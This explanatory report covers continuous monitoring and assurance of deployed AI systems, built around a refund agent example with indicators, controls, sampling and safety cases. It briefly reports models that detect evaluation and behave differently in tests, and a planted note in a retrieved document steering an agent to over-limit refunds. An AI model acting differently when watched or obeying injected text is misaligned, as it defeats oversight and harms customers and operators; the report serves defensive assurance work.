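# Continuous assurance of deployed AI systems: how monitoring can show that safety and compliance conditions still hold, and what missing evidence means

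## What is continuous assurance of a deployed AI system?

Continuous assurance is the practice of checking, for as long as an AI system is in use, whether the conditions for its approval still hold. Organisations usually approve a system based on tests run before release, on one version with one set of tools and data. After release, users make requests that no tester thought of, the supplier may replace the model, and the organisation may rewrite its own rules, so the tests then describe an earlier system. Continuous assurance involves gathering new evidence during operation to judge whether a condition holds, the system has broken it, or there is too little evidence to tell, in which case the condition's status is *unresolved*.

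For example, an online shop might build a customer-service agent by connecting a language model to its order records and payment software. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, consults the refund policy, and pays or refuses a refund. The shop approves the agent on the condition that at most 1 case in 100 breaks the refund rules. A case is one customer request, from the first message to the final decision. It breaks the rules if the agent pays a refund that the policy forbids, pays the wrong amount, or refuses a refund that the policy grants.

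*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may go into use, defines a *configured system* as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. For its refund agent, the shop approved a configured system made up of one version of the language model, the text that instructs it, the payment tool and its spending limit, the order database, the policy document, and the staff who approve large refunds. If the shop changes any of these, it is running a different configured system, even if the model stays the same. A *condition* is a stated requirement that the configured system must keep meeting for its approval to stand. *R-BED* has a single independent author, who states that nobody has validated the method empirically, so its value so far lies in its definitions.

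### Why a test before release stops being enough

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the range of interactions that a live system meets. For example, the shop's testers write tidy requests about one item, while a customer asks for half the price of a bundle, paid partly with a voucher, and pastes in an old email that promises an exception. The report also cites research in which some models could detect that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in real use.

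Outputs also vary. The refund agent may grant a refund the first time it receives a message and refuse one the next time it receives the same message. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business AI systems, notes that the same evaluation can return different scores on different days, and treats a single passing run as weak evidence. For example, if the refund agent breaks the rules in 3 cases out of 100, three times what the condition allows, a test of 50 independent cases would still find no violations about 22% of the time.

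After deployment, the system and its surroundings change. *AI Assurance* warns that a provider may update the underlying model without announcing it, so a system can pass today and fail tomorrow even though the organization using it has not changed any code. The surroundings can also change while the system stays the same. *AssuranceOps*, an article from DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance services to shipping and other industries, gives the example of a vision model on an autonomous ship. The model may encounter fog, worn sensors, and unfamiliar objects in a new port, and operators may come to rely on it in ways that nobody planned.

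Such a decline can go unnoticed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, observes that a model's performance may fall without any obvious system failure, while the usual technical measurements, such as processor and memory use, stay normal. A refund agent that has begun to pay claims outside the return period still answers quickly and politely, and the customers it pays have no reason to complain.

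Tests before release still matter because a tester can force a rare event that might not occur in live use for months. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to validate AI agents, describes checking during operation as a necessary layer that closes a gap left by static tests but does not replace the other evidence.

### Controls, indicators, labels and coverage

A *control* is a mechanism outside the model's judgment that prevents, limits or reveals a failure. If the shop's payment server rejects every refund above a set amount, whatever the model has written, the server check is a control. A line in the prompt that forbids large refunds is not a control, because the model determines whether the line has any effect. Srivastava illustrates the difference with an invented refund agent. A note planted in a retrieved document led the agent to attempt a refund above the limit in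 3 of 20 trials. After the operator added an independent check on the server, planted notes misled the model as easily as before, but none of 60 forced attempts went through.

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that helps show whether a condition holds or a control works. The shop could track the share of cases that end in a refund, the number of payments the server rejects each day, or the share of reviewed cases in which a reviewer found a violation. Only the last measures the condition itself. The refund rate, for example, may double because a supplier shipped a faulty batch, even if the agent followed every rule.

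Someone has to verify violations before they can be counted. A *label* is the verified answer to whether one output or action was right or broke a rule. To label a refund case, a reviewer reads the order history and the policy that applied on that day, then decides. Reviewers have to be paid for this time, and some labels arrive late. For example, the shop may learn that a claim was false only when the warehouse opens the returned box and finds it empty.

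*Coverage* is the share of the system's activity that a given evidence source observes. If reviewers read 200 of 10,000 cases in a month, their coverage is 2%. A *blind spot* is activity, or a kind of failure, for which no source in use could produce evidence. The 9,800 unread cases are not a blind spot if each could have been sampled. But if the agent also answers phone calls that no log, sample or complaint form covers, those calls are a blind spot, and reading more chat cases will not shrink it. There can also be blind spots within the cases reviewers read. Reviewers who see only the agent's last message cannot notice that it opened another customer's account earlier in the case.

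### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and assurance

People often use these four words interchangeably, which can lead an organisation to mistake a measurement for a judgment.

In an *evaluation*, someone chooses inputs, runs the system on them and scores the results. Rao and colleagues define *monitoring* broadly, as any measurement, possibly continuous, made once a system is in at least partial operation. By that definition, a shop that reruns its old test on the live agent every Monday is both evaluating and monitoring.

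An *audit* is a check by someone independent of the people who build and run the system. The auditor may look at the refund cases, the server limit, or the monitoring itself. Srivastava grades independence in four steps, from a team that assesses its own system to an outside party with no commercial dependence on the result. The AI field has not settled how auditing differs from monitoring. Participants in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

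*Assurance* is a justified judgment that a condition holds. It takes the other three as inputs and adds the reasoning that connects them to the condition. DNV compares it to presenting a case in court, with a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. An engineering team may have automated tests, dashboards and a way to roll back a bad release, and still be unable to tell a regulator which safety claims its evidence supports, or whether that evidence is still valid after the last model update. DNV has a commercial interest in making this point, but the point is fair.

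Srivastava keeps the result of a test, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy in separate records, so that none of them can replace another unnoticed. In an early test of his invented agent, none of 25 forced attempts at an over-limit refund succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could still have been as high as 13.7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so the claim that the agent met the small pilot's 10% limit remained unresolved. The shop's limit of 1% is ten times stricter.

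### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of its sources is accounting. Auditors traditionally examined a company's records after the fact, and large computer databases made that harder. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, set out a method for auditing such databases continuously and contrasted it with the traditional approach. The profession has since separated monitoring from auditing. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), continuous monitoring is management's ongoing review of whether controls operate effectively. Internal auditors carry out continuous auditing and, according to the institute's *GTAG* page on the same guide, can use it to offer "continuous assurance to the board and senior management". The two activities may use the same data, but they differ in who carries them out and for whom, which answers the question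 from NIST's workshops about as well as anything in the AI literature does.

The link between monitoring and approval comes from information security. NIST's guideline on continuous monitoring, by Dempsey, Johnson and colleagues, aims at ongoing assurance that an organisation's security controls match the risk it is willing to bear. NIST's glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* defines "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk, and the control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* allows a different frequency for each type of control. US agencies need an official's authorization to run a computer system. FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014) reported that they could move to ongoing authorization once they had such monitoring in place and the responsible official agreed. The parallel with AI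 is close but imperfect, because a program can read from a machine whether a security update is installed, while a person often has to decide whether a refund broke the policy.

From safety engineering comes the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DNV describes the usual weakness: teams write the case late, maintain it by hand and update it sporadically, until it no longer matches the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a "living safety case", which ties performance indicators to individual claims and gives every piece of evidence a timestamp and a trace to earlier versions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) has a similar idea, continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from operation can strengthen a claim,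 challenge it or invalidate it. A small update might then call for only a local recheck, while a deeper change could bring down several claims at once. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) asks for more: every change to the software or its environment should automatically reveal which claims and tests it affects and which evidence remains usable. Both papers present this as work still to do. (Evidence can also expire with time alone.)

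### The state of monitoring practice

The broadest survey of the field so far is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from participants and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below gives examples of these categories for the refund agent.

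| Category | What it measures | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of reviewed cases that break the refund rules |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times, failed calls to the payment tool |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people involved | Whether customers understand why the agent refused |
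| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Refund attempts that planted text has triggered |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people downstream | Whether one group of customers bears most wrong refusals |

The 1-in-100 condition falls mainly under functionality, although its content is a set of rules. This shows how much the categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

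The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all still immature. Several of the gaps and barriers it lists apply directly to the refund agent. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review or a correction. A shop that never measured its agent's violation rate at approval cannot tell whether this month's rate of 0.8% is normal or means the agent has got worse. The report also describes a lack of ground truth, meaning trusted labels for checking outputs. It quotes earlier research that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

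It is also hard to see what a deployed system is doing, because developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information. The model's supplier knows when it changed the model but doesn't know the shop's refund policy, and the shop cannot inspect the model. Logs scattered over several machines make it even harder to reconstruct a single case. Participants also found it unclear what the plan was for acting on problems that monitoring does catch.

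The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but nobody measured how many organisations lack baselines or how often a failure went unnoticed because a label was missing. The organisers took notes but made no recordings, and two of the three workshops were by invitation. The appendix gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendance it lists for the three events adds up to 216.

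The literature review covered papers released by June 2025. A review by Nirujan and colleagues, which includes papers from 2026 conferences, suggests that little has improved since then. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposed architectures and prototypes but far fewer evaluations in realistic production settings. Their two screeners also often disagreed about which papers belonged in the review (Cohen's kappa was 0.28 at the full-text stage, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which is consistent with a field that lacks settled terms.

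According to the NIST material, participants mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality but lacked good methods for measuring it. For compliance, they first had to work out what to monitor, and they found this difficult.

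## How does a safety or compliance condition become something that can be monitored?

Compliance may be hard to monitor because rules rarely specify a measurable quantity. Safety engineers start by writing down why they expect a condition to hold. For each reason, they look for a measurement that would show if it were false, decide which results would require action, and name the person who must act.

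### From a condition to a response

A safety case starts from a claim, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say should explain precisely what "safe" means (*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute). Koopman (2021), a self-driving car safety engineer, gives the example of a claim that a car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the car detects them and steers around them, or stops if it can't. These steps are smaller claims with their own evidence, and engineers can keep checking each one once the car is on the road.

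The refund agent's condition is that at most 1 case in 100 breaks the refund rules. Suppose the shop gives these reasons for expecting it to hold:

- The model applied the policy correctly in nearly all tests, and customers' requests resemble the test requests.
- The payment server rejects any refund above $500, whatever the model has written.
- The server holds any refund above $100 until a member of staff approves it.
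- A log records every tool call, and each month reviewers read 200 of the 10,000 cases, chosen at random, so the shop would notice a decline.

Writing the argument down shows where the server limit and the human approval don't help. If only 500 of the 10,000 cases involve more than $100, these two controls do nothing about the other 9,500. They also can't catch a wrongful refusal, because a refusal never reaches the payment server. They limit how much money one mistake can cost, but the condition counts mistakes of any size. For most cases, then, the condition depends on the model applying the policy correctly, which only the sampled review measures.

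The argument also holds only within certain limits, called its *scope*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a required part of any safety case. The shop's scope might be one version of the model answering chat messages under the current policy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind described its evaluations in detail but skipped the steps of linking them to specific safety requirements and to a target level of confidence. Without those links, a reader can't tell which test result would have changed the conclusion.

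The table below completes the chain for the refund agent. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of indicator | What the shop measures | Act if | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Violations among the 200 reviewed cases | 5 or more in a month | Head of customer service | Staff approve every refund until someone finds the cause |
| Control: server limit | Refunds above $500 that go through, in live use or in forced attempts | 1 or more | Payments engineer | Switch off the payment tool |
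| Control: human approval | Deliberately wrong requests that staff approve | More than 1 in 20 | Support manager | Give each approver fewer requests and more training |
| Control: tool-call log | Payments in the bank's records with no entry in the log | 1 or more | Platform engineer | Repair the log and check the affected cases by hand |
| Assumption | Share of cases that involve bundles | More than 10% (5% in the tests) | Product manager | Send bundles to staff and test the agent on them |
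| Process | Share of planned reviews finished within a week | Below 95% | Quality manager | Bring in more reviewers |

The threshold for violations has to allow for chance. An agent whose true violation rate is exactly 1% would produce 5 or more violations in a monthly sample of 200 cases about one month in twenty. Fewer than 5 violations in a month doesn't show that the condition holds, because a sample of 200 is too small.

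The owner needs the power to carry out the response. If the payments engineer has to wait for a committee before switching off the payment tool, the agent can keep making payments in the meantime. Srivastava therefore asks for evidence that the organisation would detect a problem before it causes harm. *Measuring Safety Performance* (2013), a set of guidelines for aviation companies, makes the person who runs the process the owner of each measurement, supported by measurement specialists.

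Responses can also vary in severity. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) says that an operator of self-driving cars may lower their speed, keep them out of certain areas, or in an extreme case take the whole fleet off the road. Similarly, the shop could lower the amount the agent may pay without approval, stop it from handling bundles, or switch it off.

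### What each kind of indicator can miss

Indicators of harm measure the condition most directly, but they show a failure only after the harm has happened. According to the aviation guidelines, where serious accidents are rare, a low count can give a false impression of safety, and by the time the count rises it is too late to prevent those accidents. Refund violations are more common than serious accidents, but the shop still learns of them only after the money has been paid out or the customer has left.

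An indicator of control effectiveness is useful to the shop only if the control has had something to stop. Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, illustrates this with "elephant powder", which supposedly keeps elephants away. Seeing no elephants doesn't prove that the powder works, or that there were any elephants to begin with. If no refund above $500 went through in March, the server may have blocked forty attempts or the agent may never have tried. The table therefore includes forced attempts.

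Indicators of assumptions can give earlier warning than counts of violations. Suppose the shop starts a voucher campaign and the share of bundle cases rises from 5% to 25% in a week. The test results no longer represent the requests the agent receives, although nobody yet knows whether it handles bundles badly. The shop can count bundles on the same day, while reviewers may need weeks to find enough violations to be sure that the violation rate has changed.

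Process indicators show whether people did the work that the argument relies on, but they can stay good while the condition fails. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the policy document that both the agent and the reviewers use. The agent keeps paying refunds on day 20, and the reviewers pass them all. They finish all 200 reviews on time, so the process indicator stays at 100%. The recorded violation rate also stays low, because the reviewers are applying the old rule.

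Human approval can fail in a similar way. A manager may report that staff approved all 500 large refunds, as the rules require, when each approval took six seconds and staff rejected no requests. Srivastava treats very short decision times combined with near-total approval as a sign of rubber-stamping. Safety professionals call the wider problem "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

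The shop still needs process indicators, such as a count of completed reviews. If reviewers stopped reading cases, they would record no violations, and without that count the shop might conclude that none had occurred.

### Safety performance indicators in aviation and automated driving

Aviation has used such measurements for decades under the name *safety performance indicators*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, defines one as a data-based parameter used to monitor and assess safety performance, and pairs it with a target for a given period. *Measuring Safety Performance* distinguishes *lagging* indicators, which count events that have already happened, from *leading* indicators, which describe present conditions that may affect future safety. For example, the number of times an aircraft runs off the runway per 1,000 landings is a lagging indicator,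 and the share of changes to operating procedures that went through a risk assessment is a leading one.

Some events fall between the two because they did no damage but could have. An airline may count landings in which the aircraft came in too fast or too high, because some of them end with the aircraft off the runway. The guidelines allow this only if the airline can show that the minor event correlates with the serious one. The same test applies to the refund agent. A rise in rejected payments is easy to count, but it is a poor warning of wrong refunds if most rejections come from expired cards. The guidelines also describe the temptation to choose whatever is easiest to measure, and state that a company has no direct measure of its own safety.

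UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, ties indicators more closely to the argument. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured value compared with a threshold to check a particular claim in a safety case. By this definition, a camera's 1% rate of missed detections isn't yet an indicator, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. A measure of ride smoothness isn't one either if no safety claim depends on it. Similarly, the reply time of the shop's agent may matter commercially, but it isn't an indicator for the refund condition.

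A single bad event doesn't necessarily disprove a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, the company has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether it was the one the safety case allowed for or part of a trend. Similarly, one wrong refund doesn't breach a limit of 1 in 100.

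UL 4600 doesn't let companies rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues add that the standard treats a claim as false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but the claim may still be false if the indicator stays within it, because the indicator covers only some of the ways the claim could fail. When a measurement is based on a sample, crossing the threshold doesn't prove the claim false either, as the example of the agent that reaches 5 violations by chance shows. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for losses that occur while every lower-level indicator looks normal, since these reveal gaps in the set of indicators. The shop would have such a gap if customers kept winning refund disputes through their banks while every row of its table looked normal.

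### How Denney and Pai connect measurements to risk

When an indicator crosses its threshold, it shows which claim is in doubt but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose a way to calculate that change. Each of their indicators has a metric, a threshold, and an *exposure*, the period or number of occasions over which to count. They attach each indicator to a part of the safety case, such as a claim, an assumption, or a *barrier* (their word for a safeguard that stops a hazard from leading to an accident). A risk model then links the barriers to the probability of the accident.

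Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway while taxiing, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line. If the network can no longer be relied on, for instance because the line is hidden, a barrier is supposed to disengage it. The calculation has four steps:

1. In 32 tests before approval, the barrier worked 24 times, which gives an estimated reliability of 24/32, or 75%.
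2. Denney and Pai set the indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.
3. To free the runway sooner, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the network disengages. Measured against the original requirement, the barrier now fails 4 times in 10 operations. Adding these results to the earlier ones gives (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or about 71%.
4. The risk model combines this figure with a new estimate of how often the line is hidden. The probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

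The risk is now about one and a half times the approved level, but it is still in the "low" category, so a manager who looks only at categories would see no change. Then the operators also relax the emergency braking. The probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the approved level and more than the approval allows, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin *practical drift*. Each change makes the work easier, and people take the absence of accidents as proof that it was safe. At the shop, staff might raise the approval limit from $100 to $200 during a busy December and leave it there in January because nobody complained. Denney and Pai propose keeping the metric unchanged when operators relax the safeguard. The shop would go on counting refunds between $100 and $200 as payments without the approval its argument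 relied on, so the figures would show the change.

The numbers in the example are invented, but they show how hard it is to learn from small samples. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would have a nearly 50% chance of failing more than twice in 10 operations, so the indicator would often raise an alarm when nothing had changed. The paper's prototype also carries only averages through the calculation, so the final risk figure has no margin of error.

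### How much to rely on a control

An argument that relies on a control is only as good as the evidence that the control works. Organisations often report that a control is "in place", which could mean that someone wrote it into a document or that someone tried to break through it for a month and failed. Srivastava distinguishes such cases with a ladder of four levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

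A control is *present* if it exists and someone has recorded it. It is *designed* if a reviewer has confirmed that it does not depend on the model's judgment, that the model cannot bypass it, and that it fails safely. For the $500 limit, the reviewer would check whether the agent could split a $900 refund into two payments of $450, and whether payments stop if the server's check fails.

A control is *observed* if its measured performance under realistic attack meets a threshold fixed in advance, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, none of the 60 forced attempts on a refund agent succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. That result meets a threshold of 10% but not one of 5%, and a control that misses its threshold stays at "designed". The top level, *verified*, requires an independent check of the evidence, by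 either a separate function with its own reporting line or an outside party with no commercial stake.

If a failure could do severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires the control against it to be at least observed and expects it to be verified. He counts human approval as a control only if staff have shown that they catch planted errors at a normal workload, and only if they can block the payment.

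Srivastava, an independent researcher, calls the ladder a proposal. Neither it nor the rest of his framework has been tested empirically, so there is no evidence yet that organisations that use it have fewer failures. It is still useful as a set of questions, because a shop that has never tested its refund limit by attempting a refund above it would have to admit that the limit is only "designed".

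### Can fairness or dignity be monitored?

One objection to this approach is that some conditions can't be reduced to an indicator. Fairness is partly measurable, but someone first has to decide what it means, and they can't settle that by measuring. Suppose 10% of refund claims from regular customers break the policy, and 20% of those from first-time customers do. An agent that applied the policy perfectly would refuse first-time customers twice as often. If the shop defined fairness as equal refusal rates, the agent could meet the definition only by breaking the refund rules. It would pass without breaking them if the shop compared rates of *wrongful* refusal instead.

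Dignity is even harder to monitor. An agent may follow every rule and still make a bereaved customer prove three times that her husband has died. The shop could count complaints about such treatment, but many people who feel humiliated never complain.

A condition can be part of the assurance argument even if no single number captures it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* mentions earlier work that places ethical principles such as fairness at the top of the argument, as claims to break down and support. Srivastava records harms to dignity separately and refuses to convert them into money, so that savings elsewhere can't cancel them out. The ICAO-hosted aviation guidelines suggest that qualitative judgments should be made by people who did not define the indicator. The shop could ask several trained readers outside the support team to judge a random sample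 of conversations, and check how often they disagree.

The guidelines also recommend that companies check the systems and processes meant to produce an outcome when they can't measure the outcome directly. But process indicators can look good while the condition fails. For example, a shop can train all its staff in respectful communication and still run a disrespectful agent. The objection is therefore partly right. Monitoring can find some violations of dignity, but a low count is weak evidence that customers are treated with respect. Someone has to judge whether they are, and take responsibility for that judgment.

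### What happens when people are judged by the indicator?

Another objection applies even to conditions that are easy to measure. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good guide to its target once people are under pressure to improve the measure. The law generalizes a point that the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control.

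Suppose the shop pays its support manager a bonus whenever reviewers find fewer than 2 violations in 200 cases. The manager could lower the recorded violation rate by improving the agent, but also by telling reviewers to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, or by keeping difficult cases open past the end of the month so that they never enter the sample. The aviation guidelines advise managers not to act for the sake of a good score.

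The usual defence against misleading indicators is to measure the same condition in more than one way. If reviewers report fewer violations while more customers win their appeals, at least one figure is misleading. The guidelines treat such contradictions as a possible sign that the indicators are faulty. UL 4600 similarly recommends that companies compare predictions based on their leading indicators with what later happened, and adjust the indicators.

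It also helps to separate the people who set the threshold from the people it applies to. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, makes the regulator responsible for developing safety targets and thresholds for automated vehicles, under the authority that approves the vehicles. The manufacturer is consulted, and the operator is only informed. Srivastava adds random audits, in which an organisation picks cases without regard to its usual monitoring priorities, so that nobody can predict which ones will be examined.

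These defences come from practical guidance and proposals, not from experiments comparing organisations with and without them. They work only if the person under pressure can't also influence the second measurement. If the support manager also decides appeals, both figures can improve while the agent gets worse. The shop would do better to have the reviewers report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on what they find.

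## Which sources of evidence are available, and what can each one show?

The indicators in the shop's table draw on reviewers' verdicts, the payment server, the bank's records and the tool-call log. The shop could also count complaints, rerun its old tests every week, or let a researcher study the agent. These sources cover different cases, and some of the people who control them have an interest in the result. The table below compares eight sources for the refund agent. Its times and costs are rough guesses.

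| Source | What it observes | How soon | Cost | Who controls it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and telemetry | Every recorded step, such as an order lookup or a payment | Seconds | Storage and engineering time | The shop, and the model's supplier for its own part | Whether a refund was right |
| Automated judge | The text and steps of every logged case | Minutes | One or more model calls per case | The shop or the judge's vendor | Mistakes that the judge shares with the agent |
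| Human review of a random sample | 200 of 10,000 cases, in depth | Days | About 33 hours of work a month | The quality team | Failures too rare to turn up in 200 cases |
| Later outcomes | Returned boxes, appeals, bank disputes | Weeks or months | Work to match outcomes to cases | The warehouse, the bank, customers | Most wrongful refusals |
| Repeated tests on a fixed set | Answers to the same requests each time | Hours | Low once someone has written the tests | The engineers | What customers are asking now |
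| Complaints | What customers notice and dislike | Days | Staff to read them | Customers and the support team | Most wrongful payments |
| Incident reports | Failures that someone thought worth reporting | Days to years | Low to read, high to investigate | Whoever reports them or runs the database | How common a failure is |
| Outside observers | Behaviour visible from outside, plus whatever the shop opens to them | Irregular | Fees, or staff time to give access | Researchers, auditors, regulators | Anything they have no access to |

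### Logs and automated judges

*Telemetry* is the data that software automatically sends out about its own operation. The most useful form for an agent is a *trace*, which links the steps of one run in order. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trace records each unit of work, such as a model call or a database lookup, as a "span" with its own duration and a link to the step that started it. If the agent pays $80 for a $60 kettle, the trace shows which order it opened, which paragraph of the policy it retrieved, and what amount it sent to the payment tool.

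A trace can cover every case within seconds, but it doesn't record whether the system handled each case correctly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures look like normal operation. In one of their examples, a system retrieves a real document and cites it for a conclusion the document doesn't support. The refund agent might cite the paragraph on faulty goods when it pays a customer who had simply changed her mind. The log would show a lookup, a retrieval and a payment, exactly as it would for a correct refund. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

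Failures can also stretch over several sessions. Suppose the agent has a memory, and in March a customer writes that loyal customers get 60 days to return goods. If the agent stores this claim and applies it to another customer in May, a reviewer who reads only the May case will find a wrong refund but not where the error came from.

An automated judge is a second model that reads each case and decides whether the agent followed the policy. It costs far less than a human reviewer and can read all 10,000 cases. But its verdicts can be wrong, and the shop has to check them against human decisions to learn how often. If the judge reads the same outdated policy document as the agent, it will approve the same wrong refunds.

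### Why the reviewed cases must be a random sample

Human review is slow. At ten minutes a case, 200 cases take about 33 hours, and all 10,000 would keep about ten people busy full time. Reviewing only the cases that look suspicious saves time and is a good way to find violations, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

Suppose the judge flags 300 of the month's 10,000 cases, and reviewers read all 300 and find 60 violations. The violation rate for the month is then at least 0.6%, but it could be higher because nobody has read the other 9,700 cases. Those could contain no violations or 500, and the reviewers would still have found the same 60. The 20% rate among the flagged cases can't be applied to the whole month, because the judge picked those cases for looking wrong.

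In a random sample, every case has a known chance of selection, so the share of violations in the sample is a fair estimate of the share overall. Suppose reviewers also read 200 of the 9,700 unflagged cases, chosen at random, and find one violation. That rate of 0.5% suggests about 48 violations among the unflagged cases. Adding the 60 already found gives an estimate of 108 in 10,000, slightly above the shop's limit. This estimate is rough because one violation in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.8% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so the true total could be as high as about 330. However, it covers all the shop's cases, which would not be possible using the flagged cases alone.

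The shop can lose this advantage through small decisions. If the support team may replace a case because its file is "incomplete", the messy cases will drop out of the sample. If the shop draws the sample from the log, cases that never reached the log cannot be selected. Random samples are also poor at finding rare failures. If the agent opened the wrong customer's account in 5 of the 10,000 cases, a random sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. To find such failures, the shop needs logs, automatic checks on every case, and forced attempts.

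### Later outcomes and repeated tests

Outcomes such as an empty box at the warehouse or a bank dispute that the customer wins are often better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but they arrive late and cover cases unevenly. Warehouse staff will eventually notice if the agent refunds a coat that the customer never sent back, but a wrongly refused refund produces no later outcome if the customer gives up.

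According to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, a fairly common way for hospitals to monitor AI is to compare its past results with the radiologists' reports by hand. This is relatively simple because radiologists write the reports anyway. But if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report, their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI was right.

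A fixed test set gives quick results because the correct answers have already been decided. It is especially useful after an update. If the agent's score on the same 500 requests clearly falls overnight, the system or the test setup must have changed, since a change in what customers ask can't affect the score.

However, the score reflects the mix of requests the testers chose, which can differ from the mix in real use. Suppose the agent breaks the rules in 0.5% of ordinary cases and 6% of bundle cases. In the shop's tests, 5% of requests involve bundles, so the expected violation rate is about 0.8%, which is within the limit. When the voucher campaign raises the share of bundles among real customers to 25%, the real rate rises to about 1.9%. Repeating the test would still give about 0.8%, because neither the agent nor the test mix has changed.

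Repeating a test doesn't help either if the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that such recognition has become more common. Kasneci and Kasneci add that a system can pass single-message tests and still fail over a long conversation, for example when a customer argues with the agent for twenty messages.

### Complaints, incident reports and outside observers

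A count of complaints lacks a *denominator*, the total number of cases they came from. Suppose the shop received 40 complaints from 10,000 cases in March and 60 from 20,000 in April. The number of complaints rose, but complaints per case fell from 0.4% to 0.3%. The shop can calculate this rate because it counts its cases, but it still doesn't know what share of wronged customers complain. If it adds a complaint button to every chat, complaints may double without any change in the agent.

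The people who complain are not typical either. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that pop-up surveys are mostly ignored, or answered only by unhappy people. Rao and colleagues, citing other research, also note that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. With the refund agent, customers who were refused a refund complain, including some who had no right to one, while customers who received too much money mostly keep quiet. If the agent becomes too generous, complaints could therefore fall while violations rise.

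Incident reports are also filtered, because someone has to consider the event worth reporting. Another workshop participant said that incidents were "so dependent on news coverage". An agent that mistakenly pays one customer $10,000 is newsworthy, but one that underpays 5,000 customers by $2 each may never be reported, even though it costs customers $10,000 in total. Rao and colleagues also report that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents and that each public database uses its own criteria, so even a comparison between two databases means little. A single report still proves that a failure can happen, and the shop can add it to its test set the same day.

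*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of 30 widely used agents. The other 22 aren't necessarily safer, because researchers may have looked at them less.

Outsiders can find problems that a supplier missed or preferred not to publish. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offered hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that an external check found the model performed far worse than advertised. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

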